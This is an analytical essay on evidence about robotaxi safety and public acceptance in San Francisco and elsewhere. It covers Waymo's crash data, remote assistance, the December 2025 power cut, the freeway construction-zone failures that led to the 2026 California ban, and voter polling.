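The crash-rate evidence above is all about Waymo, except for the few hundred thousand Cruise miles in the Berkeley study. The institute identified 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that a person might have reported to the police. It couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company because the federal rule requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and the counts alone don't show how safe the cars were.

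California has been a partial exception. The CPUC collects mileage from companies that carry passengers, which allowed Chen and Shladover to rate Cruise. But Chen and Shladover complained that the agency let companies redact most of what they filed. At the time of their study, the DMV required companies to report mileage only while they were testing, so the reports stopped when a company moved to commercial service.

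Even crash counts can mislead someone who doesn't know how each company fills in the forms. When a car has no driver aboard, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who tried to study driverless cars by selecting only the crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and only one from all other companies combined.

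A June 2025 change to the federal rule freed companies from reporting every scratch, but it also skewed the crash data. If nobody is hurt and the damage is $1,000 or less, a company must now report a crash only if it involved a single vehicle or the company's own car did the hitting. Companies must therefore still report a light bump by a robotaxi, but not an equally light bump from another driver. Reported crashes will fall even if the cars drive exactly as before, and robotaxis will look responsible for a larger share of those that remain.

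In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. The researchers want every company to report its miles each month, by place and by whether a person was driving or supervising. They read every crash description by hand, which they say won't remain practical as fleets grow. A language model like Jang's might be used instead. With similar criteria and a similar set of crashes, Jang's model classified 27% as possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 22%.

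With mileage figures, it wouldn't take long to learn something about a smaller company's safety. Human drivers in the four cities have about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, so by the same rule of three, a fleet that drove 2 million miles without one would have shown that its rate is lower. Zoox may already have driven that far, or it may be far short. Tesla's cars in San Francisco have a person at the wheel, so even a complete record of their miles and crashes would measure the driver and the software together.

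## Failures that crash rates do not count, and the people who help the cars

Waymo's crash rate doesn't include a car that stops in an intersection without hitting anything, even if a fire engine is stuck behind it. It also doesn't include a car that speeds past a road crew and misses everyone, and the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. These failures have hurt few people, but they are better evidence of which situations the cars can't handle than most crashes are, because other drivers cause many of the crashes.

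### The power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point and knocked out traffic lights at major intersections. Fortune (2025) reported that people filmed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

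Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm its choice first. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the jams.

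As a hypothetical example, suppose 70 workers are on duty for 3,000 cars, and each request takes a minute to handle. If every car requests help once an hour at a random time, about 50 workers are busy on average and few cars wait long. But if 1,000 cars in one city request help in the same minute, the last one waits about 14 minutes. By then, the cars helped first may have reached another dark traffic signal and requested help again.

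Stanford CIS, a research center on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street could require moving the cars in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Such jams can also happen without a blackout. One passenger reported being stuck behind a cluster of Waymos for 50 minutes, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

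Waymo's fix was to send its cars information about power cuts, so they would cross intersections with dead traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans. Only another large outage would properly test either change.

The power cut is evidence that a precaution designed for a small fleet can fail in a large one, especially when every car has the same problem at once. It is much weaker evidence that the software can't handle dark traffic signals, since the software handled thousands of them.

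### What the remote workers may do

Waymo calls the people who help its cars remote assistance agents. They respond to the cars' requests but don't passively watch the cameras, and a car can reject a path that an agent suggests. The software resolves most of its requests before an agent replies, according to Particle News's summary of Waymo's letter to Congress.

Waymo wrote the letter in February 2026, after Senator Edward Markey and Representative Buddy Carter raised concerns about remote staff, including some in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company as saying that agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle." A partial exception is the Event Response Team, a US-based group that deals with crashes, police and towing, which has a tool that could make a stopped car creep forward at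 2 miles per hour.

Connection delay is a good reason for this division of labor. Waymo put the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds from its US centers and 250 from abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 7 feet in the first interval and 11 in the second. It travels twice as far by the time a reply arrives, plus the distance it covers while the agent thinks. Steering remotely through traffic with that lag would be dangerous, but the lag hardly matters when an agent is telling a stopped car whether a lane is closed.

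Waymo (2026) reported that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Of the companies Senator Markey questioned, only Waymo used overseas staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

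Waymo's one agent for 43 cars can't be compared directly with the 1.5 support workers per car that press reports attributed to Cruise in 2023, because the two figures count different things. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week, or one for every ten cars. The Cruise figure may also have included other kinds of support staff. Waymo still seems to need far fewer people per car than Cruise did, though the gap is smaller than the difference between the raw figures.

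Waymo's numbers also set an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. In a week, the cars drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides. Even if every agent had spent every minute helping one car at a time, that would be less than two minutes of help per ride, or about 4% of driving time if the cars averaged 15 miles per hour. The true share is probably well below this, because agents need some idle time to answer quickly.

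The ceiling doesn't show how often the cars request help. It would allow a ten-second question every mile or a 15-minute rescue every 85 miles, but those would be very different cars. Senator Markey sent 14 questions to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies, including one about how often people intervene. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that every company refused to disclose this.

That refusal leaves a large gap in the evidence. A falling number of requests per mile would be one of the clearest signs that the software was becoming more capable, and a steady number would suggest that Waymo was growing mostly by adding cars and staff. Even regular counts of agents and cars would help, because the February figures give the ratio of agents to cars on only one date and can't show whether it is improving.

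### Whether a car that asks for help is driving itself

A car that asks remote staff for advice can still count as Level 4 on the SAE scale, as long as nobody has to take over. But it doesn't meet the standard Rodney Brooks applied to his 2032 prediction, which rules out remote help.

A more useful test is what the car does when no help arrives. If it would crash, the remote worker is in effect a backup driver, but if it would stop and wait, the software is responsible for safety and the worker keeps the service moving. The December power cut came close to testing this, since many cars had to wait for late answers. The harm that Waymo and Fortune describe was congestion. This evidence suggests that the cars can drive themselves but still need human help to run a taxi service.

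The distinction matters to people who use the cars as evidence about AI and jobs. A taxi driver works for the whole trip, while Waymo's agents spend less than two minutes on each ride on average. So most of the labor of driving is gone, whatever the remaining help is called.

Remote agents could still affect safety, because a wrong answer could send a car into danger with nobody aboard to correct it. Senator Markey's office argues in its report that remote assistance needs far stricter safeguards when a car has no safety driver.

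A bigger weakness is that the human agents normally help only when a car requests it. If the software misjudges a scene without registering any uncertainty, the car won't send a request, and nothing will prompt it to stop. The power cut couldn't reveal this kind of error, because the cars that caused trouble had requested help.

### Fire crews and police

When San Francisco opposed the expansion of robotaxi service in 2023, its main complaint was that stalled cars got in the way of fire crews and buses. The usual defense, that the car stopped safely, is incomplete because a stop that protects the passenger can still delay an ambulance on its way to someone else. Waymo's crash figures will not include that delay or its consequences.

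Under rules that California has since adopted under Assembly Bill 1777, a company has 30 seconds to answer when the police, a fire crew or another emergency official calls. Those officials can also electronically request that a fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains.

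Waymo said after the power cut that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Training and hotlines are sensible, but they shift some of the work onto emergency crews, who need no special training to wave a human driver out of the way.

The new rules work better at a building fire than on a freeway. A car going 65 miles per hour travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds and more than two miles in two minutes, so a police officer trying to hold back fast traffic needs the car to understand the situation by itself.

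### Construction zones on the freeways

Waymo's cars have repeatedly misinterpreted freeway construction. The sequence below combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later news reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
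| May 19 | Waymo's safety committee restricts freeway driving |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall the software on 3,871 cars |
| June 16–29 | The cars receive new software |
| Late July | Freeway rides begin to return |
| November 5 | Three cars enter an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| November 11 | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California's freeways |

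Elliot Slade was riding back to San Francisco on Highway 101 in May when his Waymo reached a construction zone. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," he told ABC7 Los Angeles (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). Police followed the car. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which Slade wrote that he had "felt utterly helpless."

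Waymo told NHTSA that the Phoenix errors happened because the cars hadn't recognized the closure signs. It restricted freeway driving there until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. It said the Bay Area errors a month later happened because the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

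The second explanation is more interesting because it doesn't require the sensors to have missed anything. A car that drives between two cones to get away from a slow truck may have located both cones to the inch. Its mistake would be treating them as obstacles with a gap between them, when experienced drivers take a row of cones to mean that people may be working on the other side. Levy and Murnane's example of a softball rolling into the street involved the same kind of error.

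The recall covered every Waymo capable of driverless freeway travel. Waymo owns all of them, so it installed the new software itself. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked those zones higher among freeway hazards, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, and it let remote agents do more if a car entered one.

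Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report the return until July 29, so the earlier driving may have been limited. The new software then ran on public freeways for a little over three months before the next known failure.

On November 5, three cars drove into the closure near Burlingame, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, holding traffic behind their patrol cars while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo near the front edged toward an opening. Officers swerved to close it, and the car eventually moved back into line.

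Accounts of the traffic break differ somewhat. Potter writes that the car hesitated, while Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, writes that it tried to speed past the police, and dates the encounter to early the following week. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or afterward, so the officers had to stop the car with their own vehicles.

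Waymo's recall software may not have been meant for this situation. The company told NHTSA that the update improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone," but this was a traffic break to clear debris. Barmann asked whether the cars recognize police only when their lights are flashing, but the published accounts don't include an answer.

The DMV cited both incidents when it restricted Waymo's permits on November 11. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*), a DMV spokesman blamed "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and said they had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May cases. The order applies to driverless cars, which can still use surface streets. Waymo says it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

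Waymo then halted freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. It had allowed freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Barmann reported that San Francisco riders also lost airport trips for the second time that year.

Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations within their operating domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department gave no timetable, and by early December 2026 there was no report that it had lifted the restriction.

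### Errors that return after a fix

The simplest explanation for the freeway record is that the software generalizes poorly to unusual scenes. Engineers correct the cases they have seen, and the cars then fail in slightly different ones. Waymo's cars got the closure signs in Phoenix, the cones in the Bay Area and the moving patrol cars wrong, though most drivers would easily recognize all three as instructions to stay out of part of the road.

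Waymo had a similar problem with flooding in the spring of 2026. In early May, it told NHTSA that on faster roads a car might slow down, but not stop, after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). All the affected cars received an interim remedy. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported. This is weaker evidence than the freeway case because an interim remedy isn't a finished repair, but here too the car detected the hazard and then responded wrongly.

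Several of the fixes also work by telling the cars about a situation in advance. After the power cut, Waymo sent them information about outages. After the construction errors, it improved how it identified planned closures and gave remote agents more to do. These are good ways to run a safe service, and human drivers use traffic reports too, but they reduce how often the software has to interpret an unfamiliar scene unaided. A long run without errors would therefore be only modest evidence that the software had become better at interpreting such scenes.

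Waymo and its defenders can reply that the cars usually stop safely when they are unsure, and that an improvement reaches the whole fleet. The second is an advantage over human drivers. Waymo updated 3,871 cars in two weeks, but when one person has a close call in a construction zone, almost no other drivers learn from it.

Shared software also spreads mistakes. Seven Waymos drove into construction in the Bay Area on the same day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. The cars run much the same program, so a scene that causes one car to make a mistake is likely to cause the next to make it too. Human errors vary more, so several drivers in a row are less likely to enter the same work site by mistake.

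The claim about safe stops holds up fairly well on city streets and badly on freeways. The cars stopped too readily during the power cut, kept going at speed in the construction zones, and slowed without stopping in the floods. A system can stop safely only if it recognizes that it has reached its limits, and in the construction zones and floods the cars either didn't recognize this or reacted too weakly. Stopping in a fast lane is also much more dangerous than stopping on a city street, so caution alone can't solve the problem.

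The available counts can't show whether the recall helped. Waymo's filing describes 13 entries into construction zones, on three days, between the start of freeway rides in November 2025 and the pause in May. There were three known entries, all on one day, between late July and early November. Entries therefore occurred on one day every two months before the recall and on one day in a little over three months after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The earlier count is also incomplete, because Waymo told NHTSA that it had considered "other events" as well. A proper comparison would need the number of freeway miles or, better, the number of construction zones the cars passed correctly.

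Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing in the recent Highway 101 cases. There are too few known cases to show that the risk of a collision is low. Even if none of the 16 cars known to have entered construction zones had hit anything, the chance of a collision on each entry could be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. This calculation treats the entries as independent, but several cars entered the same sites together, so the real uncertainty is larger.

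The DMV's finding shows that Waymo's corrections hadn't solved a problem that both the company and its regulator knew about. We can't tell from it whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers in construction zones, because people also stray into closed lanes and usually leave no record if they hit nothing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that Waymos in Austin have also failed to yield to school buses, a basic rule that human drivers routinely have to follow.

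Poor generalization is the better explanation of the freeway cases, at least for scenes where people have temporarily changed the rules of the road. This is compatible with the low injury rate on surface streets, because such scenes are a small part of ordinary driving and most of them end without a crash. The DMV's conditions should help distinguish real improvement from another narrow fix. They cover emergency vehicles and other roadway situations as well as construction, so software that had only become better at recognizing cones wouldn't meet them.

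## Whether San Franciscans accept the cars, and what acceptance shows

The share of San Francisco voters who support letting driverless cars carry passengers in the city rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is a local political group that favors the cars, and it titled its article about the result *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025).

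### Two San Francisco polls

For the 2025 poll, the firm FM3 interviewed 802 voters by phone and online, in English and Chinese, from July 10 to 20. It asked whether they supported or opposed "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers.

| Answer | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
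| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |
| No opinion | 6% | 4% |

The poll's wording is neutral, and the 23-point rise in support is too large to be chance. GrowSF's results don't include the 2023 sample size, but even if it was only 400 voters, chance would rarely move support by more than about 6 points.

GrowSF's sympathies give more reason to doubt its interpretation than its numbers. It says that "the most vocal critics have been won over," but two separate polls can't show that. The totals would look the same if some strong opponents had become mild ones while mild opponents became supporters. An advocacy group also chooses which questions to ask and publish. GrowSF's *July 2026 Poll Results* (2026), from interviews with 662 voters, includes no question about robotaxis, so there is no third point on the trend.

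In the spring of 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle reported a poll of 1,077 registered voters in which 42% considered self-driving cars "a good thing," 18% reacted negatively, 39% had mixed feelings and 2% weren't sure. The article, which the trade magazine Mass Transit reprinted, doesn't give the interview dates or the full question.

The gap between GrowSF's 67% and this 42% doesn't necessarily mean that support collapsed within a year, because the two polls asked different questions. GrowSF asked whether the city should allow the cars and offered no middle answer, while the Chronicle asked what people thought of them and let them say they had mixed emotions. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transportation chief, put himself in the "mixed emotions" group. He likes that the cars are convenient and obey speed limits, but dislikes the congestion and their tendency to park in bike lanes. A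 voter with the same views could easily have told GrowSF that the city should allow the cars.

In both polls, 70% of people who took a side favored the cars. The Chronicle poll would also have shown roughly 67% support if about two thirds of its torn voters had supported allowing the cars, and just under 62% if they had split evenly. The two results are therefore compatible with no change in support, or with a modest rise or fall.

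Both polls predate the freeway ban of November 2026, and no later San Francisco poll seems to have appeared by early December. The Chronicle's poll came after the power cut of December 2025, so one very visible failure hadn't turned most voters against the cars.

### Opinion in places with fewer robotaxis

Opinion is much less favorable elsewhere. YouGov asked US adults whether they would allow driverless taxis in their own city or town (*Driverless Cars*, 2025) and repeated the question eight months later (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). In Toronto, where Waymo began testing in October 2026 and plans to carry passengers in 2028, the polling firm Liaison Strategies asked about paid rides with no driver. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) describes the results.

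| Place | Dates | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | July 10–20, 2025 | 802 voters | 67% | 29% |
| United States | September 17–21, 2025 | 1,164 adult citizens | 24% | 58% |
| United States | May 1–5, 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens | 31% | 51% |
| Toronto | November 14–15, 2026 | 1,000 residents | 36% | 51% |

YouGov drew its samples from people who had signed up to take surveys, while Liaison used automated phone calls. The gap between San Francisco and the other places is far too wide for this difference in method to explain much of it.

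In Toronto, 64% supported testing with a driver in the car, so most of the resistance is to removing the driver. Liaison also asked people to choose between a Waymo and a car with a driver, both arriving at the same time. When each ride cost $20, 71% chose the car with a driver and 15% chose the Waymo. When the Waymo was $5 cheaper, 27% chose it. But Liaison conducted the poll days after the freeway ban, and there is no earlier Toronto poll to compare it with, so we can't tell whether that news affected the answers.

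Los Angeles County is a more useful comparison because it also has the cars, though they are less a part of daily life there than in San Francisco. LABarometer, a University of Southern California survey, covered 1,280 residents between February 20 and May 10, 2026. Only 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, while 28% had used Uber, Lyft or a similar service.

Only 9% of respondents to the survey considered driverless cars safe from accidents or injuries, against 12% for ride-hailing with a driver, a difference that could be chance. But 23% considered driverless cars safe from harassment or crime, against 17% for rides with a driver. Women accounted for nearly all of this gap, with 21% of them considering the driverless service safe from harassment or crime and 13% the service with a driver.

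Opinion in Los Angeles therefore doesn't reflect the crash record. By Waymo's count, its cars have about 65% fewer injury crashes per mile there than human drivers. The answers about harassment also help explain one of GrowSF's results. When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars were safer than human driving and 16% said they were safer than ride-shares. Some of the 16% may have been thinking about how drivers treat passengers, which isn't evidence of how well the software drives.

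### Why San Francisco changed its mind

GrowSF credits familiarity and the cars' safety record. People who have ridden in the cars are much more comfortable with them. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* analyzes a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026. About 72% of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who hadn't.

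Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* reports a similar pattern from February 2026, using a stricter standard. Among its 5,119 respondents, 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else.

But people who already trusted the cars were more likely to try one, so riding can't have caused the whole gap in trust between riders and non-riders. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older, and that riders also had higher incomes and more education. Younger, richer and more educated people were more comfortable with the cars to begin with.

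Even if it had, riding alone probably wouldn't explain the change in San Francisco. If a first ride raised the chance of supporting the cars by the full 51 points, the share of voters who had taken a ride would have had to grow by 45 percentage points in less than two years to raise support by 23 points. If the effect were half as large, that share would have had to grow by 90 points, which is hard to believe when Waymo had been open to everyone for only a year.

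Far more people see the cars every day than ride in them. By 2025 most San Franciscans had probably waited beside Waymos at lights and crossed in front of them hundreds of times without incident. A June 2026 poll in Texas gives modest support to the explanation that this familiarity makes people more accepting. FOX 4's *Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards* (2026) reports that 36% of people in Austin considered driverless cars safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Waymo's service had been available for longer in Austin than in the other two cities, but Austin's residents also differ from theirs in other ways.

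Cruise's departure is at least as good an explanation. GrowSF's first poll came at a bad time for the industry. Mission Local's *Cruise autonomous vehicles malfunction and clog up North Beach* describes how about ten Cruise cars jammed North Beach on August 11, 2023, the day after the state approved the expansion. TechHQ's *Driverless just a drive by?* (2023) reports that a concert crowd booed when the host thanked Waymo for its sponsorship.

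The September poll preceded the crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, so support may have fallen below 44% before it recovered. By July 2025, a question about driverless cars in San Francisco was in practice a question about Waymo. Cruise's cars had crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo's in the Berkeley comparison, so many voters could have become more favorable without changing their standards. Better driving by Waymo is a weaker explanation, because its injury record had hardly changed since 2023.

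Changes in who lives and votes in the city could explain only a little of the rise in support. In the Chronicle's poll, 54% of moderates called the cars a good thing, compared with 25% of progressives, a gap of 29 points. For turnover alone to raise support by 23 points, moderates would have had to replace progressives in about 80% of the electorate.

The makeup of San Francisco's population helps explain why the city is friendlier to driverless cars than the country as a whole. In the May 2026 YouGov survey, 44% of people with family incomes above $100,000 were enthusiastic about driverless cars, compared with 26% of those below $50,000. In a July 2025 Marist Poll survey of 1,542 US adults, 31% of people in big cities said they were very likely to try a driverless taxi, compared with 14% in suburbs. But none of these groups comes close to San Francisco's 67%, so local experience probably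 matters too.

Cruise's exit and daily familiarity are the two best explanations, but these polls can't distinguish between them. Surveying the same San Franciscans every few months from 2022 could have, because Cruise disappeared within days while familiarity grew slowly.

### Cones, fires and KitKat

Opponents have been visible far out of proportion to their numbers. In the summer of 2023, activists discovered that they could immobilize a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. The prank worked because the same caution that protects pedestrians kept the car from moving, and because there was no driver to remove the cone.

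Other attacks destroyed cars. In February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in Chinatown, a crowd smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire. In June 2025, people at protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles burned several Waymos. During the protests in San Francisco, Waymo suspended service in large parts of downtown and the Mission, according to Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared*.

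GrowSF's pollsters found 67% support a month later. Vandalism is poor evidence about general opinion, because a handful of people can burn a car that most of the city likes. It is also unclear how much of the anger was about the cars. The June protests were mainly against the federal government, and an expensive car with nobody in it was easy to attack.

The death of a cat had more political effect than the fires. In October 2025 a Waymo ran over KitKat, a neighborhood favorite who lived at a corner market in the Mission. Soon afterward, Supervisor Jackie Fielder held a rally against driverless cars with support from the Teamsters, which represents many professional drivers. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicles* page accuses her of exploiting a tragedy. Fielder also wanted counties to be able to decide whether to allow the cars. KQED's *Waymos* (2025) mentions her proposal in describing the service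 as both popular and polarizing.

KitKat's death doesn't appear in any of the crash comparisons, which count injuries to people, airbag deployments and insurance claims. Nobody has a good estimate of how many pets human drivers kill per mile, so one cat's death can't show whether Waymo's cars are worse. In a letter printed by Axios San Francisco (2026), a reader complained that Waymo stories in general leave out critical context when they present anecdotes without rates.

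He has a point about safety statistics, but the statistics don't address everything people were angry about. When a human driver kills a neighborhood's cat, the neighbors know whom to blame. Waymo could cut such deaths to almost nothing, and people would still have no individual to hold responsible for the next one.

Unions also object that the cars will take drivers' jobs, and this objection gets stronger as the cars improve. According to the Chronicle's article, much of the lobbying for tighter rules on Waymo comes from unions that represent ride-hail drivers. Many people outside the unions share the concern. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 59% named job losses among drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as named technical malfunctions. A voter who thinks the cars can replace every taxi driver may oppose them for that reason, so opposition doesn't always mean doubt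 about what the cars can do.

### Empty miles

Transport planners worry most about traffic. Tumlin pointed out that Uber and Lyft had also promised to reduce congestion. He cited county transportation authority studies that, according to the Chronicle, attributed two thirds of the growth in traffic from 2010 to 2016 to ride-hailing. Driverless cars add miles driven without passengers, which the industry calls "ghost miles."

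A simple calculation shows why the effect is hard to predict. With nearly half of Waymo's recent California miles empty, every two-mile ride comes with about 1.8 miles of driving without a passenger. What this adds to the streets depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled:

| What the two-mile ride replaces | Miles of traffic before | Miles with Waymo | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taxi that is empty equally often | 3.8 | 3.8 | None |
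| The passenger's own car | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| A bus, bicycle or walk | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The first row may be close to the truth for taxis. Streetsblog San Francisco's *autonomous cars* page summarizes a 2026 study which found that driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as ordinary taxis do. The table ignores the driving people do to find parking, and counting it would make the second row a little less bad for Waymo. The last row is the main concern, because a comfortable ride at any hour may tempt people away from the bus.

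Waymo's cars could drive empty less if they waited at the curb between rides, but that would take up public space. Kucera (2026), in *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo*, objects to giving one of the world's most valuable companies free use of streets that residents pay for. Empty driving and curb use both grow with the fleet, so residents could reasonably come to like the cars less as they spread, even if every car drove perfectly.

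### "Gradual and underwhelming"

Many San Franciscans have mostly stopped noticing the cars, and neither love nor hate them. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, has lived in the Bay Area for most of the years since 2009, and for much of that time self-driving cars seemed to her about to arrive there. She expected some ceremony when they did, but writes on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that their arrival in her own life was "gradual and underwhelming."

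People who think AI is advancing fast attribute this boredom to the AI effect, the habit of no longer regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Douglas Hofstadter described the effect in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and credited the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, whose version was "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." If people always raise the standard this way, no achievement will impress them for long, and their boredom is not evidence that progress is slow.

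In *Robotaxis*, Epstein describes getting used to driverless cars in a single trip. He took his first Waymo from the top of Nob Hill, expecting a thrill. The car handled steep hills, traffic lights and aggressive drivers, and he found the ride "truly unremarkable," although he also called the technology "unimaginable a decade before."

Driving is a fair example of the AI effect because experts such as Levy and Murnane called it hard long before anyone had a reason to play down its difficulty. Anyone who now says driving was never a serious test of machine intelligence needs to explain why these experts thought it was.

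People can have good reason, though, to think less of a task after a machine succeeds at it. Sometimes the success shows that the task required less than they had assumed, and they are correcting a mistake rather than moving the goalposts. Computers beat the best chess players largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so it was sensible to conclude that chess demands less general intelligence than it had seemed to. The same may be partly true of driving, if simple caution can replace much of the common sense it seemed to need.

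Grace's disappointment also had little to do with how the cars drove. For years Waymo served only part of the city, and she nearly always wanted to travel to or from Berkeley, across the bay. She took a couple of rides, one of which "might have even had transport value." Later she learned that the service reached down the Peninsula and apparently included the airport. She planned to take a Waymo from her flight to downtown and a Lyft the rest of the way home, and was still excited about it.

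Her experience and Epstein's are therefore evidence about different things. Epstein was bored even though the car did everything he asked, as the AI effect predicts. She was underwhelmed because it couldn't take her where she was going, and she was right about that limitation. However hard the service was to build, it accounts for only one in every 16,000 miles driven in the US and has changed little in most people's lives.

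The AI effect is a good reply to anyone who treats boredom as evidence against progress, but boredom is hardly evidence for progress either, because people also get bored with machines that have no intelligence. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, told the Chronicle that people "used to be very scared of elevators," which once had human operators too. The public has since lost interest in elevators, though they involved no breakthrough in machine thinking.

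### What residents can judge from experience

Residents are good judges of failures that happen often. In 2023 they saw cars stall in front of buses and fire engines, and their low opinion of the cars, especially Cruise's, was reasonable. If Waymo's cars were blocking streets all over the city today, residents would notice. They still see smaller failures. An Axios San Francisco reader watched a Waymo stop for a floating plastic bag and hold up traffic for a whole cycle of the lights. The Chronicle's 39% with mixed feelings probably includes many people who have seen something similar.

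Someone who rides three miles in a Waymo twice a week could do so for decades and probably never learn from experience whether it was safer than a human driver, because injury crashes are rare. That person travels about 312 miles a year. At Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of being in one during a year is about 1 in 4,800. With a human driver at the city's benchmark rate, it would be about 1 in 480.

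Public support is therefore decent evidence that the cars have become reliable in everyday situations, but almost no evidence about whether they are as safe as the crash data suggest. A supporter who says the cars are safer than human drivers is either relying on published figures, most of which come from Waymo, or generalizing from how calm the ride feels.

The same problem affects people who distrust the cars. In the May 2026 YouGov survey, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and only 7% chose a driverless one. Most of them had never been in a driverless car, and the question covered all driverless cars, including those from companies without a useful safety record. The majority's answer would be badly wrong about Waymo on city streets, and it doesn't show that the technology fails to work.

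Many of the advantages people see also have nothing to do with driving skill. When YouGov offered a list in the same survey, 45% chose not having to tip, 40% availability at all hours, 34% the lack of social interaction and only 17% fewer accidents. A taxi service could offer the first three with mediocre software and a lot of remote help. Price is a disadvantage, since the Axios writer had seen Waymo fares of $30 for trips that might cost half as much with Uber or Lyft. People who pay extra for a driverless ride give stronger evidence of liking it than people who only tell a pollster they approve.

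The public is an even less reliable guide to how fast the technology will spread. The Miami Herald's *Most Americans not ready to own, lease driverless cars* reports that about a third of Americans told Gallup driverless cars would be common within five years. Yet in YouGov's May 2026 survey, only 30% said the cars were already widespread or would be by 2049. "Common" is a weaker word than "widespread," but the difference between five years and more than twenty suggests that many people have no firm view and are influenced by how the question is asked.

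### Liking the cars and worrying about AI

Acceptance of robotaxis hasn't made the public comfortable with AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly.

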